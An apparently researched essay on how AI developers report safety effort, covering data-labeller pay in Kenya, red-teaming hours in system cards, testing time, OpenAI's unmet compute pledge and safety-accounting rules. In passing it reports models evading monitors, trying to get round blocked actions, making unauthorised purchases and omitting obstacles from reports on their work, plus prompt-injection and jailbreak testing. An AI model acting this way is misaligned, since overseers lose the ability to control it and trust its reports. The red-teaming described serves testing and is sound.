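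None of the five guidelines requires developers to publish anything, so a developer could follow them all and leave outsiders no better informed. The pay guideline is also open to interpretation. Sama said it based its wages on the Anker methodology, a standard way to estimate a living wage, but Fairwork found that Sama left dependants out of the food costs. Two companies could both claim to pay a living wage even if one calculated it for a single person and the other for a family.

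### Vendors and workers up to 2026

Fairwork's two assessments of Sama show that outside checking can lead a company to promise changes and can test whether it makes them. In 2023, Sama first scored zero out of ten, then five after it promised 24 changes. Two years later, Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had made seven of those changes, and lowered the score to three. Sama had set a minimum salary of about $238 a month in Kenya, but it offered no permanent contracts, and workers feared they would not get another contract if they complained. The company did not let the researchers visit its sites or survey all its staff, so they found 32 workers through unions, other contacts and social media. A low Fairwork score can mean either poor conditions or a lack of evidence.

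There is also evidence that Sama's jobs helped people. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, describes a randomised trial by the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar with 1,115 young people in Nairobi. Those who received training and a referral to Sama earned 37 per cent more than the comparison group, while training alone made no difference. The trial measured earnings and employment, so it does not show whether reading violent text harmed the people who worked on OpenAI's filter.

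Those gains depended heavily on one client. In April 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta was ending a contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. In November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the company was winding down and selling its assets. Sama's records of the hours and wages behind OpenAI's filter may now be harder to obtain, which is a reason for developers to collect such figures while a project is under way.

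Workers have meanwhile formed their own organisations. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who had worked on Meta, ByteDance or OpenAI projects formed a union in Kenya. Koebler's (2026) *'AI Is African Intelligence'* reports that the Data Labelers Association, also Kenyan, campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI data company and says he developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. In the United States, Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes low wages, unpaid training and a lack of mental health protection among data workers.

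### Why developers stay silent and workers want disclosure

Developers have plausible reasons to disclose little. Rivals could use a list of vendors and prices to see where a company gets its data and what it pays. Detailed labelling instructions could help someone write harmful text that the filter would miss. A developer that published its rules on targets and counselling might find it harder to argue in court that the vendor alone controlled the working conditions. Disclosure also risks bad publicity. After TIME's article on Facebook moderation, a Lufthansa subsidiary wanted Sama to remove evidence of their relationship from its website.

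Partnership on AI has suggested that companies may hide their dependence on data workers when they celebrate the efficiency of their technology. In Shaikh (2026), *Exploited Data Workers Are "the Secret Ingredient of AI Itself"*, a sociologist says that companies deliberately make workers in poorer countries invisible. Companies have a much stronger case for keeping labelling instructions secret than for withholding headcount, hours, country and average pay, none of which would help anyone evade a filter.

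Disclosure would make it easier for workers to bargain and complain. A labeller who knows that the client pays $12.50 an hour can ask where the money above their own wage goes. If the developer published figures, workers would also not have to break a confidentiality agreement or risk their next contract to make conditions known. All four of Perrigo's interviewees insisted on anonymity because they feared for their livelihoods.

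The workers' targets may also have affected the quality of the safety work. If their account is right, they had two to four minutes for each passage, and just reading a 1,000-word passage takes about four minutes. A hospital or regulator relying on the filter would have good reason to want to know how much time the workers had.

However, publicity can hurt the workers it is meant to help. When Sama dropped OpenAI's work, most of the labellers moved to jobs without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work "was a way to provide for our families". If every developer had to publish the same figures, a client would gain less by dropping the one vendor that appeared in the news.

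### When models write the feedback

Developers can also use fewer people for this work. With Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a developer first trains a model on answers that the model has rewritten itself. The model then produces new pairs of answers, and a model chooses the answer in each pair that better fits a written principle. The developer then trains a reward model on those choices, as RLHF does with human choices. In the original version, models compared answers for harmlessness, but people still compared them for helpfulness.

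The number of human safety labels could therefore fall to zero in a year when a company made more safety comparisons than ever, because a model would do the judging while staff wrote principles and checked the model. Similarly, people labelled passages for OpenAI's filter for a few months, and afterwards the classifier could screen text without them. A yearly count of labellers would have dropped just as the filter came into use.

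Fewer people may then have to read disturbing text, but a figure of zero for human labour can hide earlier work. In their 2024 answers to the transparency index that *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes, several companies stated that they used no human labour to create training data. Those answers leave open whether the companies relied on a model trained on other people's labels. To make the figures comparable, a developer would have to count human and model labels separately, name the model that wrote the feedback and report how many of its judgements people had checked.

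## System cards: long reports of test results, few figures on effort

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a year after the InstructGPT paper, but this time it published no figures for contractors, training prompts or computing power. Its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time.

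These reasons justify withholding some numbers better than others. A rival, or someone who wanted to build a dangerous model, could learn a lot from GPT-4's size and training method but would gain little from knowing how many hours people had spent testing it.

OpenAI did publish a little about that work. The GPT-4 system card, about 60 pages long, reported that more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk had tried to make the model misbehave. OpenAI later added that it had spent more than six months on safety between the end of training and release. The best-known result was that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content. Readers could not tell how much work this improvement had taken.

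### People, hours and chip-hours

OpenAI still publishes occasional effort figures, but it keeps changing the unit. For GPT-4o, in 2024, it counted people, languages and countries, according to its answer for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, part of a voluntary reporting scheme. For GPT-5, in 2025, it added hours. For GPT-5.6, it gave the computing power used to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, tricks that work on many forbidden requests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, has a figure in the same unit that covers something narrower.

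| Model | Published figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | More than 50 people | Outside experts |
| GPT-4o | More than 100 people, 45 languages, 29 countries | Outside red-teamers |
| GPT-5 | More than 9,000 hours, over 400 people | Outside testers and experts in all red-teaming campaigns |
| GPT-5.6 | Over 700,000 chip-hours | Automated search for universal jailbreaks |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 200,000 chip-hours | One part of automated red-teaming, counting only the model under attack |

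The chip-hours are in units of Nvidia's A100, an older chip commonly used for comparison. A thousand A100s would take about 29 days to do the work reported for GPT-5.6 and just over eight days for Astra. Astra's reported total is more than 70 per cent lower, but OpenAI's actual effort on automated red-teaming could have fallen, stayed level or risen. The Astra total leaves out the computing power used by the attacking models and their helpers, and OpenAI calls it "a partial accounting of the overall effort". OpenAI also says that its newer attackers, such as a program called GPT-Red, achieve more with the same computing power. OpenAI did state what the Astra figure excludes, which companies rarely do.

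OpenAI gave no figures for the effort that went into other work on Astra. Four private companies tried to jailbreak the model with its safeguards on, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI described the access it gave them but not how many people took part or how long they spent. Finding nothing in a month would be much better evidence than finding nothing in an afternoon. In most of its products, OpenAI also began monitoring Astra whenever it used tools, looking for signs that the model was acting against users' instructions. The company said only that this had a "significant compute cost", although monitoring that runs for as long as people use the model could end up costing far more than the tests before release.

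System cards give far more figures on outcomes than on effort. The Astra card has more than 30 tables and more than 70 charts. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tested Astra by hiding malicious instructions in material the model would read. Given 15 attempts per scenario, Gray Swan succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra and 27 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model. In simulated office work, Astra caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 3.4 per cent of cases, down from 18.8 per cent for Sol.

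Even these numbers are hard to compare from one card to the next. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores in earlier cards directly with the latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The Astra card contains an example. Sol tried to get round a blocked action 5 per cent of the time in the original test. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI reported 7.3 per cent for Sol on a slightly updated version.

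### The newest cards

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the seven points at the top of the card. In these points, OpenAI reported that the model was its first public release to reach the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, and that it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. The other points also concern how the models behave, how OpenAI rates them or what it did to strengthen their safeguards, and none of the seven gives the amount of work involved.

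The card does give some precise counts later on. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory test in which the model predicts whether a biology experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results for the test from seven academics. This is useful for knowing where the test came from, but it gives little idea of the labour involved. The academics may have spent years on the experiments for their own purposes and an hour sending the results to OpenAI.

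Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, eight days before GPT-6.2 came out. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses headings from their joint system card, including biological threats, cybersecurity, safeguards, influence campaigns and a report by METR, an outside evaluator. The card also includes a summary of the training, which Mowshowitz calls "usual". When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed, despite the lengthy card. OpenAI had withheld nearly the same details about GPT-4 three years earlier.

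### What GPT-5's 9,000 hours mean

GPT-5 is the best case for studying a figure in hours, because OpenAI published both the hours and the number of people. According to the system card, over 400 outside testers and experts did more than 9,000 hours of red-teaming. That is an average of about 22 hours each, or roughly three working days. The total equals about five years of full-time work for one person, and is more than twice the estimate of at most 3,900 hours for Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022.

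OpenAI's launch announcement gave a second total in a passage about biological risk, where it mentioned 5,000 hours of red-teaming with partners that included the American and British governments' AI institutes. The 5,000 hours are probably part of the 9,000, but someone comparing GPT-5 with a rival's model could quote either number.

The average may also be misleading. A small group of Anthropic's crowdworkers made most of the attacks in 2022, and the hours spent testing GPT-5 could be just as unevenly divided. Some hours of testing are more useful than others. Much of OpenAI's internal team could read Astra's private reasoning and the rules behind its safeguards, which OpenAI says makes weaknesses easier to find. The four outside companies saw less, but they learned which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack, whereas a tester with an ordinary account would see only a refusal.

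Nine thousand hours is also tiny compared with the use a popular model gets. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 came out. If each spent ten minutes a week with the model, together they would use it for more than 9,000 hours every minute. Few of them would be trying to break it, and fewer still would have a tester's skills, so the testing can still be useful. But the choice of what to test matters at least as much as the number of hours.

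### The effect of the instructions

That choice depends partly on what the testers are told to do. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference the instructions can make. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on programs. The instructions ranged from one line to several hundred words. Some defined harm in detail, while others left the definition to the tester. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

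For their November experiment, the researchers took five real sets of instructions written for human testers, including Anthropic's from 2022. They had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the category, the middle one narrowed it to loss of life, and the most specific added step-by-step instructions for making a particular poison.

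A language model then acted as the red-teamer. It wrote 100 attacks for each version and aimed them at five models that anyone can download, for a total of 22,500 attacks. A standard program revised the attacks repeatedly to make them more effective. Feffer and colleagues kept the attacking model, the program and the judge the same to isolate the effect of the wording.

The broadest and the most specific instructions led to more successful attacks than those in between, and short and long instructions led to more than medium-length ones. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined harm explicitly. The same patterns appeared when a leading model was both attacker and target.

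So two companies could run the same number of attacks on the same model and report different success rates because they briefed the attackers differently. A company that wrote a careful, medium-length briefing with definitions and no examples might make its model look safer without intending to. Instructions also limit the kinds of harm that testers look for. Four hundred people told to check whether a model helps with weapons may never discover that it encourages eating disorders, however many hours they work.

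The experiment is limited evidence about GPT-5's testers. The attackers were programs, and people might pay less attention to the wording or bring their own ideas. The researchers also held the number of attacks constant, not the hours. Still, human testers have more room to interpret a vague briefing, and there is no obvious reason time would cancel the effect.

Feffer and colleagues call results "uninterpretable" without the instructions that produced them. That seems too strong, since a reader can at least infer from the 9,000 hours that OpenAI did a substantial amount of outside testing. They more sensibly suggest that developers who keep instructions secret to prevent misuse could still disclose the main features, such as the length, the subject and whether testers received examples. OpenAI could have published these details for each GPT-5 campaign without giving an attacker anything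 useful.

### Why a long card may not mean more work

Few system cards report the hours spent on safety work, so readers may use a card's length as a rough proxy for effort. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in April 2025, had six pages. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, five months later, had nearly 150, of which 65 were about alignment. The card for Claude Fable 5.1, in September 2026, had more than 200, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

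A six-page card is some evidence of how much a company chose to disclose, but much weaker evidence of how much testing it did, because companies divide their material differently. Anthropic puts some of its analysis in separate risk reports, and one part of the Fable 5.2 card covers only changes since an earlier assessment. OpenAI later added an appendix to the Astra card to cover two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The appendix includes new scores for Astra on five updated alignment tests, but much of it concerns the smaller models. Outside testers may also publish their full results elsewhere.

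Running a new model through an existing test adds a chart with little extra labour, while a month of interviews with virologists might take up one paragraph. Companies also have reasons to include material that few readers need. Mowshowitz skipped much of the GPT-6.2 card because it looked exactly as expected and was there "in case something goes wrong".

OpenAI devoted about 28 pages of the Astra card's PDF to monitorability, which is how easily an overseer can detect misbehaviour from the model's actions and written reasoning. It devoted about one page to data and training. The card reports in detail how often Astra evaded a monitor, but gives almost no information about how many people prepared the examples that taught it to behave.

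### Time for testing

Time is the one kind of effort that outside testers can sometimes measure, because they know when they received a model and when the public did. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its latest models, whereas testers had previously had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

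OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can shorten the tests a company already knows how to run, but it is less reassuring about problems nobody has thought to test for, the kind for which the two months mattered.

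A figure for testing time has to specify the test and the version of the model. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week before launch. A spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In its answer for the OECD, however, OpenAI wrote that outside red-teamers had several months with various snapshots of the model. Both accounts can be right, because red-teamers can have long access to early versions even if the developer rushes its tests of the final one.

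SecureBio, an organisation that tests whether AI models could help someone misuse biology, published the dates of its work on GPT-6.2 in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access on 26 October, 22 days before release, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. On 6 November, OpenAI sent updated versions that were closer to the one it would launch. SecureBio had a week to test these before its final report on 13 November.

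In those first four days, SecureBio found a weakness in the early version. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences, and one of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model will help someone evade the screening. With a separate layer of biological filters switched off, the early version refused only 2.1 per cent of such requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, but the weakness was worth fixing because someone might find a way round the filters.

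A short test can be useful, but SecureBio had already tested several of OpenAI's models and had its benchmarks ready, so its four days of testing relied on months of earlier preparation. A new tester might have needed three weeks just to set up. It also matters which version testers see, because the first version behaved quite differently from its replacement on this task.

The growing pace of releases makes it harder to assign any of this time to a single model. Anthropic published the cards for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The gaps are 84 and 69 days, much shorter than the six months OpenAI said it had spent on GPT-4. But successive versions can share a lot of safety work. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks discovered in earlier models, and the four outside companies had worked on several previous launches. If OpenAI counted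 only the new hours for each model, a small update would seem to have received little safety work, but if it counted all the work the update benefited from, it would count the same hours for several models.

### Late and missing cards

Some models have come out without a card. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a six-page card about three weeks later. Millions of people could use the model in the meantime. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its safety testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

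OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was "not a frontier model". In July, xAI released Grok 4, which it presented as the most capable model in the world, and took about six weeks to publish a card. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but people deciding whether to use Grok 4 in those weeks had no published results.

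Google and xAI failed by publishing late, and OpenAI failed by defining the practice so that it excluded its model. There is a reasonable argument for exempting minor models, but a developer that decides which models are minor can make its own record look complete.

### A habit that spread, and what it left out

Even with these gaps, the system card has been a success as a voluntary practice. No law required one when OpenAI published its card for GPT-4. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, though the White House could not force them to. Competitors, journalists and researchers now notice when a card is missing, which is why Google and xAI faced criticism for delays of a few weeks. The European Union and California have since made some reporting compulsory, so the newest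 cards are weaker evidence of what companies would do by choice.

System cards also cover more releases than they did at the time of GPT-4.1. The recent documents on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page include cards or addenda for an image generator, a voice model, a classifier and routine October updates to two of its smaller models. Companies correct their cards publicly too. OpenAI logged six changes to the Astra card within four weeks, one of which fixed health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. Anthropic corrected several small errors in the Fable 5 card two days after publishing it.

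The case that system cards disclose less than they used to rests mainly on their coverage of what goes into a model. OpenAI reported hours and headcount for GPT-5's outside testers, but reported neither for the four companies that tested Astra by attacking it. It also gave less detail about training data. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* stated that GPT-5.2 had learned from public internet data, data from partners, and information provided or generated by "our users or human trainers and researchers". That description was already vague, with no numbers for any of the groups. Nine months later, the corresponding passage in the Astra card mentioned only "diverse datasets" and filtering, and left out the human trainers.

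## OpenAI's promise to give a fifth of its computing power to alignment

OpenAI published *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023, less than four months after the GPT-4 system card. In it, the company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, the problem of making AI systems much smarter than people do what people intend. It also set up a team for this work, called Superalignment, under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

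The promise of computing power suited the team's plan. RLHF relies on people to judge a model's answers, and OpenAI expected that people would not be able to do this for systems much smarter than themselves. The team therefore wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. It also planned to test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the methods caught them. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

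### What the promise left open

In July 2023, OpenAI promised alignment a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date", so the amount would not grow with later purchases. OpenAI did not disclose how much it had secured, or whether that included chips it had reserved but not yet received.

The schedule was also unclear, even inside the company. A person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year at first and most of the total in the last year.

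The difference is fourfold. Suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips. At 20 per cent each year, alignment research would get 2,000 chips for four years, or 8,000 chip-years. At 5 per cent each year, it would get 500 chips, or 2,000 chip-years. If the company had 100,000 chips by the fourth year, even the larger allocation would be only 2 per cent of the total.

OpenAI was also ambiguous about who would receive the computing power. At the top of the announcement, it linked the 20 per cent to the new team. Further down, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute, including by bringing new methods into deployment. It also said the team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models, such as preventing misuse and reducing bias. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that another team's work would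 count towards the 20 per cent if it concerned superintelligence, but that routine tests of ChatGPT would not.

### Refused requests and a dissolved team

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other in May 2024. The company then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent. It got its computing power from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI's leaders reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but senior staff routinely turned down the team's requests. In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

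The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and lost his influence once Altman returned. Another said the team had been short from the start. If the five are right, the team's share depended on its leader's influence within the company, which a public commitment ought to prevent.

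All of Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, but Leike made the same complaint under his own name, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's article contains no figure for the chips the team used. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They emphasized rigorous testing of models under development over theories about controlling future ones. OpenAI also said it was spreading the team's work across the company, as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported. After that, outsiders could no longer compare the promise with any one team's budget.

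The little information available about staff came from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that only about 16 remained by August. Another former employee testified in court that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve its AGI Readiness team (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She said Superalignment ended at the same time, but the reports from May 2024 are better evidence for that date.

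In July 2024, five United States senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would honour its commitment to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research, and what steps it was taking (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that the company would keep its promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He gave no figure for how much computing power OpenAI had used so far.

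Kwon also wrote in the letter that the commitment had always applied to safety work throughout the company. Altman repeated this the next day in a post that NDTV (2024) reproduced, promising at least 20 per cent for "safety efforts across the entire company". This promise was much easier to keep than the one OpenAI had announced a year earlier, which was for superintelligence alignment, because "safety efforts" could include the work on current models that OpenAI had described separately in 2023. Altman also left out the words "secured to date".

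The reporting strongly suggests that OpenAI did not support the Superalignment team as its announcement had led people to expect. It is harder to say whether OpenAI has broken the literal promise. The four years run until July 2027, so it could in principle still make up the amount. OpenAI has not published the original total, how much of it alignment research has used or which projects qualified, so nobody outside the company can check.

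### Other proposed and published shares

Others have since suggested shares of their own. In 2024, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed in the journal Science that developers devote at least a third of their research budgets to safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research, according to Gan. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a November forum post by ptd (2026), calls on companies to commit a quarter of their computing power once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The writer chose a quarter partly because safety often accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of a nuclear plant's capital costs, but that is a share of construction spending and a poor guide to how many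 chips a lab needs.

Gan's economic model offers some support for committing to a share early. Among the fixed shares Gan tested, setting one before anyone knew how well safety research would work did little harm, unless the safety work also made models more capable, as it often does in practice. Gan also examines whether the chips should come from customers or from capability research, which OpenAI's promise left out. In one scenario, full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and moving chips from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance to 51 per cent. These percentages follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured the real chances.

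Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development carried out by AI systems took about 12 per cent. The company introduced these measurements in a September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said there that it planned to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

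Anthropic's figure is a real improvement on a promise with no record of the computing power used, but it covers only about a week, and a large training run or a batch of safety tests could have made that week unusual. It also excludes the computing power used to serve customers. If research and development took half of Anthropic's chips, for example, safety research would account for 3 per cent of the total. The figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 20 per cent, because Anthropic measured a week of research and OpenAI promised part of a fixed stock of computing power.

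OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimated that monitoring the company's models during training and evaluation added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If running those models took 10 of every 100 chips, monitoring them would take two more. The figure matches the 2023 promise only by coincidence and does not show that OpenAI kept it.

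OpenAI can evidently track its chips in some detail. Early that August, it moved work on its Astra models into more secure environments. Within a week, the chips allocated to Astra models fell by 59.2 per cent and those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A company that can measure a weekly shift between types of model should be able to report how much computing power it gives to a list of safety projects, although agreeing on the list is harder.

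### Counting safety in an invented lab

Suppose a hypothetical lab uses 100 units of computing power in a year. Most of that goes to pre-training, and some of the lab's RLHF makes the model both more helpful and less harmful. The table shows three ways the lab could define which computing power counts as safety.

| Activity | Units used | Refusal training only | All dedicated safety work | Dedicated work plus RLHF |
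|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post-training for ability | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RLHF that serves both ends | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Refusal training | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety tests | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alignment research | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Safety share** | **100** | **2%** | **6%** | **12%** |

The lab could defend any of these figures. If it had promised a share for alignment research alone, as OpenAI did in 2023, the figure would be 3 per cent. Without changing how it used its computing power, the lab could reinterpret the promise to cover safety across the company and report 6 per cent, or 12 per cent if it also counted RLHF.

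Changing the denominator has an equally large effect. If the lab leaves out pre-training, only 30 units remain, and it could truthfully announce that its 6 units of dedicated safety work are a fifth of its computing power after pre-training. If it used another 100 units to serve customers and counted both those and pre-training, the same 6 units would be 3 per cent.

Counting half of the RLHF gives a share of 9 per cent, but no measurement supports choosing half. The lab could instead count the fraction of training examples that concern safety. That fraction was about a tenth in Meta's experiment with Llama 2, which here would add 0.6 units and give a share of 6.6 per cent. This rule is at least repeatable, but it would miss any safety gained from the other nine-tenths, such as a model's learning to make fewer things up.

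Some researchers doubt that safety work can be separated from other AI research at all. Pachocki, OpenAI's current chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined" with progress in AI as a whole. One of Pachocki's examples is RLHF, which was essential to the first AI assistants. Another is monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which advances in reasoning models made possible. A lab that counted this monitoring as safety work would have to decide whether to count any of the research that made it possible.

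The opposite worry is that companies will label ordinary progress as safety. Ren and co-authors called this "safetywashing" in a 2024 study. They found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise along with models' general abilities, so a lab could improve those scores by building a more capable model and call the work safety research. On this view, only work that makes a model safer than its general ability would predict should count, and some of the invented lab's 3 units of alignment research might not qualify.

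A strict rule for what counts as safety work would exclude RLHF, which has probably done more to make chatbots safe to use than many projects labelled as safety, while a loose rule would let a company count nearly all its post-training. The strict rule is better for comparing companies because it leaves less room for judgement, provided readers understand that the resulting figure is a minimum.

How companies organise their staff can blur the boundary further. When Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was about to leave in 2026, Mark Chen told employees it was important for safety work to be "integrated with frontier-model development", The Next Web reported. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had spread the work of its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said research leaders in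 each area reported to its head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Bringing safety staff into product decisions earlier may well make the models safer, but it also mixes their hours and chips with everyone else's.

### Accounting rules that could fix the boundary

The most useful rules come from work on a different problem. Some laws apply only to models that took more than a certain amount of computing power or money to develop, which gives developers a reason to count as little as possible. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles to make such counts harder to manipulate.

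Casper and colleagues would have a developer count everything it spends on a model, including data preparation, the training of other models to teach it, and abandoned runs. Their example of a misleadingly narrow count is DeepSeek's figure for the model underneath R1, DeepSeek-V3. The company reported direct costs of less than $6 million, leaving out the cost of another model that had helped train DeepSeek-V3. Guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, allow companies to leave out discarded branches of development, which Casper and colleagues regard as a loophole.

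The same loophole would inflate a safety share. If 20 of the invented lab's 70 units of pre-training went to runs it abandoned, leaving them out would reduce the total to 80 units and raise the share for dedicated safety work from 6 to 7.5 per cent.

Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, as long as it does not make the model more capable. They don't want companies to avoid safety work for fear of crossing a legal threshold. Their examples include removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests and testing for national security risks. Developers would have to justify each exclusion in an itemised report that auditors could check.

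A safety share could use this test too, counting only work that qualifies for the exclusion. In the invented lab, the 2 units of refusal training and the 1 unit of safety tests would probably qualify, while the 6 units of RLHF would not. Each alignment project would need its own justification, so the share would lie between 3 and 6 per cent, rather than between 2 and 12. But using one definition for both purposes would require good audits, because companies could both lower their regulated total and raise their published safety share by calling a project safety work.

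Under the other principles, a developer could use reasonable estimates where exact records don't exist, for instance when it pays to use another company's model. It would not have to count what others spent on free, openly available data and models. Casper and colleagues also recommend updating the standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months. Frequent changes would make a company's safety share hard to compare from year to year unless the company recalculated its old figures.

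Their definition of development excludes human labour, so these rules could not produce a full account of safety effort. They do recommend separate legal thresholds for cost and computing power, because human-written data is expensive but needs almost no computing power, while machine-written data is cheap but needs a lot. A safety report would need both measures for the same reason.

In November, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed a more detailed plan for the record-keeping in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would keep a database of everything its chips do, measured in chip-hours, with details such as the type of work, the user, the model and the data. Auditors could check the database, and the company would publish totals. Because the plan is meant to verify an agreed slowdown, it mainly distinguishes capability research from everything else.

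They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That may be accurate enough for measuring capability research, which takes 66 per cent of the computing power in their example of a company that has not slowed down. But if the error is a share of all computing power, it would be as large as the invented lab's budget for dedicated safety work. A small safety share would need closer checking, perhaps by inspecting individual projects.

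### Whether effort is the right thing to report

Even if everyone agrees on what counts as safety work, a fixed share can reward waste. If the invented lab found a way to do its refusal training with half the computing power, its model would be just as safe, but its share for dedicated safety work would fall from 6 per cent to about 5. A lab that had promised 6 per cent would then have to use the freed chips for something else, which might be useful research or might be rerunning old tests to reach the target.

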